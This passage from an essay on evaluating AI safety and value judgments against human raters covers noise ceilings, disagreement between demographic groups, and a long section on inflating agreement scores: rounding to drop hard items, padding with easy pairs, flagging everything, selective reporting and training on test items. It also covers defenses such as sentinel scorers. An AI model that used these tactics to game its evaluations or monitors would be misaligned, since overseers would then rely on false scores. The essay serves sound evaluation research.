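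R = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

A model that knew the average view of the whole population would have a correlation of √R with one group's average. Two people in Epstein and colleagues' study of value ratings agreed at a rho of about 0.2. For a Pearson correlation of that size, the formula gives:

| People in each group | Agreement between two groups | Agreement of a perfect model with one group |
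|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

So a correlation of 0.8 is close to the best possible with ten raters but well below it with 100. A model can also agree with a person more closely than another person does, because its scores don't contain the second person's noise. A model that beats the noise ceiling therefore doesn't necessarily have better judgment than people.

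Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, found that an overall comparison with the ceiling can hide clear mistakes. In one of their datasets, five people had labeled whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers had Claude 3 Sonnet label the same items and split the results by how many people agreed. Krippendorff's alpha came out as follows:

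| Items | Share of items | People with one another | Model's majority answer with people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The model gave a different answer from the human labelers on 11% of the items where all five of them agreed. Its good overall figure in the top row makes it look able to replace a labeler, but that figure depended on the items where the labelers disagreed.

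The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model on the unanimous items. The researchers selected those items for perfect agreement, so the human score of 1.00 is automatic, and a sixth person would probably have disagreed about a few of them. The comparison favors the model on the disputed items, because majority answers are less noisy than the individual answers in the human column. Still, a wrong answer is more likely to be a real mistake when the raters all agree.

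Disputed items are poor evidence because even random answers do well on them. If two people disagree about a yes-or-no question, any third answer matches one of them. In a simulation, Elangovan and colleagues found that a random labeler could appear to agree with people as well as people agreed with one another when enough items were in dispute.

### Do people agree about the worst items?

A safety evaluator would like raters to agree on the most harmful items, and people do often agree more at the ends of a scale. Elangovan and colleagues found that experts rating the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5 agreed more on summaries with a median rating of 1 or 5 than on those in between.

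Li and colleagues found a similar pattern for harm. They had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. A language model had written the prompts at intended harm levels from 0 to 1, and people disagreed most about those from 0.4 to 0.8. But part of this pattern is unavoidable, because ratings that average 95 out of 100 can't be very spread out. The researchers also wanted mostly borderline prompts, so they aimed for only four or five (3%) at the top two levels. The study therefore provides little evidence about the most harmful requests.

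Agreement also depends on the kind of harm. In *DisaBench* (2026), four annotators rated prompts and responses for harm to disabled people. Their median ratings of the prompts ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm almost identically (rho = 0.99). When they labeled individual responses harmful or safe, Cohen's kappa averaged only 0.31, and they disagreed about 143 of the 525 responses. Agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping and lowest for pity (kappa = 0.09) and erasure (0.18). Averaging by category can thus produce an almost perfect rank correlation between people who disagree about more than a quarter of the individual cases.

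Raters' disagreements sometimes follow differences between demographic groups. In an example from *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), a user invited a chatbot to look for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully went along. Of 104 raters, 61 (59%) called the conversation unsafe, including 70% of the 23 Black raters and 36% of the 25 White raters. These two groups are small, but the overall percentage doesn't describe either of them well.

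A group that rates carefully can still have low agreement with the majority. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi et al., 2025) measured how closely each demographic group's ratings of AI-generated images, on a scale from 0 to 4, followed the severity of the harm. The scores of Black groups followed severity least closely when it was defined by the other raters' scores, but not when it was defined by the scores of trained raters with written guidelines. Removing the raters who agree least with the majority could therefore remove people who noticed harms that the majority missed.

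Mishra and colleagues also found that Kendall's tau reflects only part of how a group uses a scale. In a set of online comments rated for toxicity, tau closely followed how well each group separated severe cases from mild ones. But it had almost no correlation with how reliably a group's higher scores meant more severe comments. For example, a group might give a 3 and a 4 to equally toxic comments and still have a high tau, because it scored both well above the harmless ones.

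### An average that matches nobody

When groups disagree, their average can produce an order that none of them holds. Suppose two groups of equal size rate three responses for harm:

| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mocks a religion | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Reveals a stranger's address | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Explains how to buy a gun | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |

On average, revealing the address is the most harmful response, but neither group ranks it first. A model that copied the average order would have a tau of 1 with the averaged human ordering, −0.33 with Group 1 and 0.33 with Group 2. Adding raters would not help, because the disagreement is between groups and does not average out like individual noise. Scoring the model against each group separately would reveal the problem. Ties that come from averaging pose a similar problem.

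A model can match people's average answer to every question and still combine the answers in ways that people don't. Suppose half of a population answers 1 to two survey questions and the other half answers 10 to both. If a model answers 1 and 10 in half of its runs and 10 and 1 in the other half, it gives each answer to each question as often as the population does, so its averages also match. But everyone in the population gives the same answer to both questions, and the model never does.

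In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) tested four small language models on 143 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. For each pair of questions, Libovický computed the correlation between people's answers to the two questions, and did the same for each model's answers over repeated runs. The *self-correlation distance* measures how much the two tables of correlations differ.

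Mistral 7B came closest to Americans' average answers when it reasoned before answering and sampled its responses at random. Its mean squared error was 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1, within the range of 0.009 to 0.024 found between Western countries. But its self-correlation distance from Americans was 1.62, well above the range of 0.64 to 0.95 found between the countries studied. Mistral's answers also depended on one another more strongly than people's do. Llama 3 8B was further from the American averages, with an error of 0.059, but had a smaller self-correlation distance, 1.29.

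How much this matters depends on what the model is for. Libovický treated each run as one respondent, which makes sense if researchers want the model to stand in for a population. A developer who wants an assistant with one stable set of values has no reason to want its runs to differ as people do. But the average of people's answers may also be a poor target for that developer, because it can combine views that hardly anyone holds together.

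## How could a score be raised without improving the model?

The easy items and pooled prompts described in the previous section can raise a score even when everyone is honest. A developer who wants a higher score can use these effects on purpose, or can change how the model rounds its outputs, what it trains on or which results get published. Researchers have demonstrated some of these methods on real data, mostly in machine translation, and others follow from arithmetic.

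### Making the hard groups disappear

Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, raised a scorer's agreement with people just by rounding its outputs. The scorer was Metric-X, a program that rates translations, and the data came from the 2022 WMT contest. About 15 systems had translated each source sentence. The evaluators computed tau-b separately for each sentence, across its translations, and then averaged over the sentences. The exploit works like this:

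1. Divide the range of Metric-X's scores into a few buckets of equal width, and replace each score with its bucket number.
2. If a sentence's translations are hard to tell apart, their scores are probably close together, so they may all land in the same bucket.
3. With every translation tied, tau-b divides zero by zero and has no value.
4. The evaluators leave that sentence out of the average.
5. The sentences that remain are easier to score, so the average rises.

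When Metric-X's scores were rounded into a few buckets, the average rose by a very large margin but was computed from fewer sentences. The rounding did not improve Metric-X, and it discarded some of the information in the scores.

A test of values that averages over prompts has the same weakness. Suppose a model ranks responses to ten prompts by harm, with a tau of 0.8 on six prompts and 0 on the four hardest, for an average of 0.48. If rounding ties all the responses to each of the four hard prompts and changes nothing else, tau is undefined on those prompts, and the average over the other six is 0.8. Switching to Pearson's *r* or Spearman's rho would not help, because both are also undefined when all the scores are equal.

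A scorer can benefit from this without anyone intending it. On the contest's English-to-German data, MaTESe, which returns only a few distinct scores, averaged a tau-b of 0.281 and ranked above Metric-X at 0.270. But MaTESe's average covered only 773 sentences, compared with 1,133 for Metric-X. On those 773, Metric-X scored 0.296.

One possible fix is to count an undefined correlation as zero, but this penalizes a scorer for tying translations that people also tied. Deutsch and colleagues instead proposed acc_eq, which always has a value and so keeps every sentence in the average. But acc_eq alone can reward a scorer for tying everything. On the English-to-German data, a dummy scorer that gave every translation the same score got 0.534 and ranked fourth of 18, well ahead of Metric-X, but it came last with tie calibration.

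Under a different formula, removing ties raises the score. A version of tau that WMT used until 2020 counted a scorer's tie as an error whenever people had ranked one translation above the other. Breaking ties at random raised MaTESe's score from −0.459 to about 0.15, because about half of the guesses were right.

### Padding the test with easy pairs

If a model orders 60 of 100 hard pairs correctly, adding 900 pairs that it always gets right, such as murder versus being late for lunch, raises its accuracy from 60% to 96%. Adding 3,900 easy pairs would raise it to 99%. Easy pairs also make real progress look small. With 900 of them included, a model that ordered 90 of the hard pairs correctly would score 99%, only three points more than the first model.

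When the score covers all the pairs in a list, adding a few easy items can raise it. Fifteen borderline transcripts form 105 pairs, of which a model might order 63 (60%) correctly. Adding ten plainly harmless transcripts creates 195 more pairs. If the model gives those ten the same score, below all the others, its acc_eq rises to 258/300, or 86%.

Easy items already supply much of the score in some real tests. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, examined six test sets for programs that score image captions. Between 24% and 88% of the samples had the lowest possible human score, mostly because the caption obviously didn't belong to the image. The researchers showed that tau-c, a version of tau for data with ties, splits exactly into two parts:

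τ = w₁ × (2 × AUC − 1) + w₂ × τ_rest

AUC measures how well the program separates captions at the lowest level from the rest, and τ_rest is the tau among the captions above the lowest level. The weights w₁ and w₂ depend only on the makeup of the test set, so the choice of items determines how much each ability counts.

On Polaris, a recent test set, about 70% of the best program's tau came from spotting the worst captions. On the set where 88% of scores were at the lowest level, nearly all of the best program's tau did. For a program with an AUC of 0.96 and a τ_rest of 0.33 on a five-level scale, the formula gives a tau of 0.33 if no samples are at the lowest level, 0.60 if 24% are, and 0.65 if half are.

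Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting tau both for all samples and for only those above the lowest level. Which program scores higher can depend on which samples are included. With all samples included, CLIP-S, which compares the caption with the image, beat BLEU-1, which counts words shared with human captions, on all three recent test sets. Among captions above the lowest level, BLEU-1 was ahead.

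An evaluator can also choose items that suit one model. In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) divided human error scores for translations into meaning errors and fluency errors. They then built artificial translation systems that differed mainly in one or the other. When the systems differed mainly in meaning, ranking them by meaning errors alone matched the full human judgment on 94% of pairs, while ranking them by fluency errors alone matched it on 53%. When the systems differed mainly in fluency, meaning errors gave a 62% match and fluency errors 82%. The researchers wanted to balance such tests, but an evaluator could use the same method to favor one model. For example, a harm test whose items differ mainly in physical injury would favor a model that judges injuries well and ignores fraud.

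### Getting only the heaviest items right

Metrics weighted toward the harmful end let a model get most of its score from a few items. The table shows the average scores of models that place only the worst of 1,000 items correctly and order the rest at random. Weighted tau's weights are based on the human order, and rank-biased overlap (RBO) uses a *p* of 0.9.

| Items in the right place | Tau | Weighted tau, 1/*i* | Weighted tau, 1/*i*² | RBO |
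|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worst one | 0.002 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| The ten worst | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

A developer who knows the weights has little reason to work on the other 990 items.

A model can score well on a top-weighted tau by ranking the ten worst items correctly and ordering the rest almost at random. That score can be fair if a reviewer needs only those ten items, but it is misleading if the model has memorized them instead of learning what makes them harmful. Reporting ordinary tau as well would reveal the poor ordering of the rest, but detecting memorization would require testing the model on new severe items.

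If the weights come from the model's own order, moving doubtful items to the low-weight end can raise the score, because mistakes there count for little. This is why the tail-blind model from the earlier sections had a weighted tau of 0.98.

### Flagging everything

A monitor that flags every record catches every harmful one, and a monitor that flags 90% of records at random catches about 90% of the harmful ones. Reporting false alarms alongside misses shows that neither monitor can tell harmful records from harmless ones. If the evaluator subtracts the share of harmless records flagged from the share of harmful records flagged, both monitors score about zero.

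Padding can also make the false-alarm rate look better. If a monitor wrongly flags 40 of 100 harmless questions about poisons, its false-alarm rate is 40%. If the evaluator adds 900 requests for birthday poems and the monitor flags none of them, the rate drops to 4%, but a worried parent's question about poisons is still just as likely to be flagged. The evaluator should therefore report false alarms separately for harmless records that resemble harmful ones.

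### Reporting the most flattering result

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) showed how much a conclusion about a model's values can depend on the form of the question. Mazeika and colleagues had asked GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries, with no neutral answer available, and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for every pair among 11 countries, in both orders and three times each. GPT-4o again favored some countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but it chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale that included one.

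Someone who published only one of these results could report that GPT-4o values lives very unequally or exactly equally. Khan and colleagues attribute the inequality largely to the forced choice. That is plausible, but a neutral answer on a survey doesn't show what a model would do if it had to allocate a scarce medicine, and a small bias might appear only then. It is better to publish both results.

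The researchers found similar instability in survey answers from five language models released in 2024 or early 2025. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for an option's label instead of its full text, often shifted a model's average answer by more than the standard deviation of the human answers used for comparison, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The choice of topics mattered too. When the researchers grouped countries using only a few of six cultural dimensions, the groups matched those from the full set about as poorly as chance. A developer could therefore pick a few topics on which a model happens to agree with some culture and present this as agreement with the culture in general.

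Reporting only the best of several results raises a score even if each result is honest. If a model's true tau is 0.50 and each version of a test measures it with a standard error of 0.10, the highest of 20 independent results will average 0.69. Training adds more results to choose from, because the score changes as training proceeds. On one test set, Zhang and colleagues found that the tau of a caption scorer called Pearl varied by up to 0.05 from one pass through its training data to another. They recommend training at least three times, averaging the results, and stating how the final version was selected.

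A developer can also choose the metric after seeing the results. A developer with the tail-blind model would rather report its tau of 0.96 than its RBO of 0.14. Readers may not notice, because practice varies so much. According to *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of programs that score text, researchers have validated these programs on different tasks and datasets, with different correlation measures and significance tests.

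### Training for the score

There is little direct evidence about scorers tuned to an agreement measure. The clearest example comes from translation, and the tuning was openly disclosed. *MetaMetrics-MT* (Anugraha, Kuwanto and colleagues, 2024) combined existing translation scorers into a weighted sum, using an automated search for the weights that gave the highest Kendall's tau with human ratings from 2020 to 2022.

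On new data from the 2024 WMT contest, the combined scorer had the highest average result, 0.725, just ahead of MetricX-24 at 0.721. It beat MetricX-24 at scoring individual translations, the task used for tuning, by 0.596 to 0.586. In ranking whole translation systems, it got 0.853, slightly behind MetricX-24 (0.857) and another scorer, XCOMET (0.862). Dilanni and Deutsch found a larger contrast on the contest's English-to-German data. The combined scorer came first by acc_eq, but under their measure based on the size of differences, it got 0.393 to XCOMET's 0.443.

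The scorer ordered individual translations better on new test data, so the gain was legitimate. But the example suggests that tuning for one agreement measure may bring little or no gain on another. A model of harm tuned for tau might likewise improve on the many ordinary pairs but not on the few severe ones.

A scorer tuned on a small or narrow sample may also learn that sample's quirks. *AutoMetrics* (2025) describes a method that generates scorers for a new task from only about 80 examples with human ratings. The method improved Kendall correlation with human ratings by up to 33.4% over earlier methods. But the paper warns that adding a lot of synthetic data from few sources can produce scorers that reflect artifacts of the dataset instead of quality, and that automatic filtering misses some of them.

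There is stronger evidence that training on the test items themselves can raise a score. Zhang and colleagues found that Pearl's training data contained 68% of the samples in the Polaris test set, nearly always with identical human ratings. When they retrained Pearl without any samples from the test sets, its tau on Polaris fell from 0.613 to 0.576.

A drop like this could mean that Pearl had less data to learn from, so the researchers compared the two versions on different parts of the test set. Training on the overlapping data raised tau by 0.064 on the samples that Pearl had seen, but by only 0.012 on samples with unfamiliar images. The gap on the familiar samples also grew with each pass through the training data, from 0.025 to 0.104, as one would expect from memorization. Pearl ranked 12th on Polaris without the overlapping data, and would almost certainly have ranked first with it.

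The overlap between Pearl's training data and the Polaris test set arose because newer datasets reused older ones, and Pearl's developers had not reported results on Polaris. Overlap does not always inflate a score much. DENEB, another caption scorer, gained less than 0.01 even though its training data contained half of the Polaris test set. One likely reason is that DENEB's data included each shared caption only once, while Pearl's repeated each one about six times.

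### What the defenses leave open

Fixing the metric in a written plan before testing prevents a developer from later picking the one that makes the model look best. The plan should also cover the items, the wording of the questions, the rule for ties and any cutoff. It can't stop someone from running trial versions of the evaluation before writing the plan, and it lets a developer train for exactly what will be measured. If the chosen metric drops undefined groups, announcing it early also gives the developer time to choose a rounding that raises the score.

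Keeping the items secret makes them harder to memorize, which matters most when ten items determine most of the score. But a developer who can submit 20 versions of a model and see each score can still keep the one that scored highest by luck. Secret items can also turn up in training data if they came from a public source. This overlap may not be apparent from file names, so Zhang and colleagues compared the images' pixels and the text of the captions. Secrecy also prevents outside readers from checking whether easy pairs make up most of the test, though an independent auditor who can see the items would help.

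Publishing the number of groups behind each average exposes the rounding exploit. Evaluators can then compare two models on the groups where both have a defined score, as Deutsch and colleagues did with the 773 sentences. But that comparison ignores the other 360 sentences on which Metric-X had a score, and these may be the hard ones. Counts of excluded items also leave out hard cases that the evaluator never collected.

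Another defense is to test the evaluation itself. In 2024, Perrella and colleagues, who also criticized tie calibration, introduced *sentinel scorers*, programs trained on human ratings but not given the information needed to judge a translation properly. One receives only the translation, another only the source text, and a third only a human reference translation. If a sentinel ranks high, the evaluation is rewarding something other than the ability to judge translations.

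Dilanni and Deutsch examined the sentinels' results on the 2024 English-to-German data. One sentinel was given only the translation, so it couldn't check whether the meaning was right. It ranked sixth of 26 scorers by acc_eq, but 16th by their own measure. They think it mainly detects errors of fluency and style, which people don't weight heavily. The other two sentinels gave every translation of a sentence the same score, so they couldn't help anyone choose between translations. They still ranked 13th and 15th by a Pearson correlation pooled over all sentences, because some sentences are harder to translate than others.

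For a test of values, one sentinel could see the response without the request, another the request without the response, and a third only the response's length. If the length-only sentinel scored nearly as well as the best model, a high score on that test would be weak evidence of moral judgment.

A sentinel can rank high even when the test is sound, because partial information is sometimes enough. Working instructions for a bomb are dangerous whatever the user asked, so they can be judged from the response alone. A low-ranking sentinel rules out only the shortcut it was built to use. If the harmful responses in a test all contain swear words, a sentinel given only the response's length may do badly while a model that counts swear words gets a nearly perfect score.
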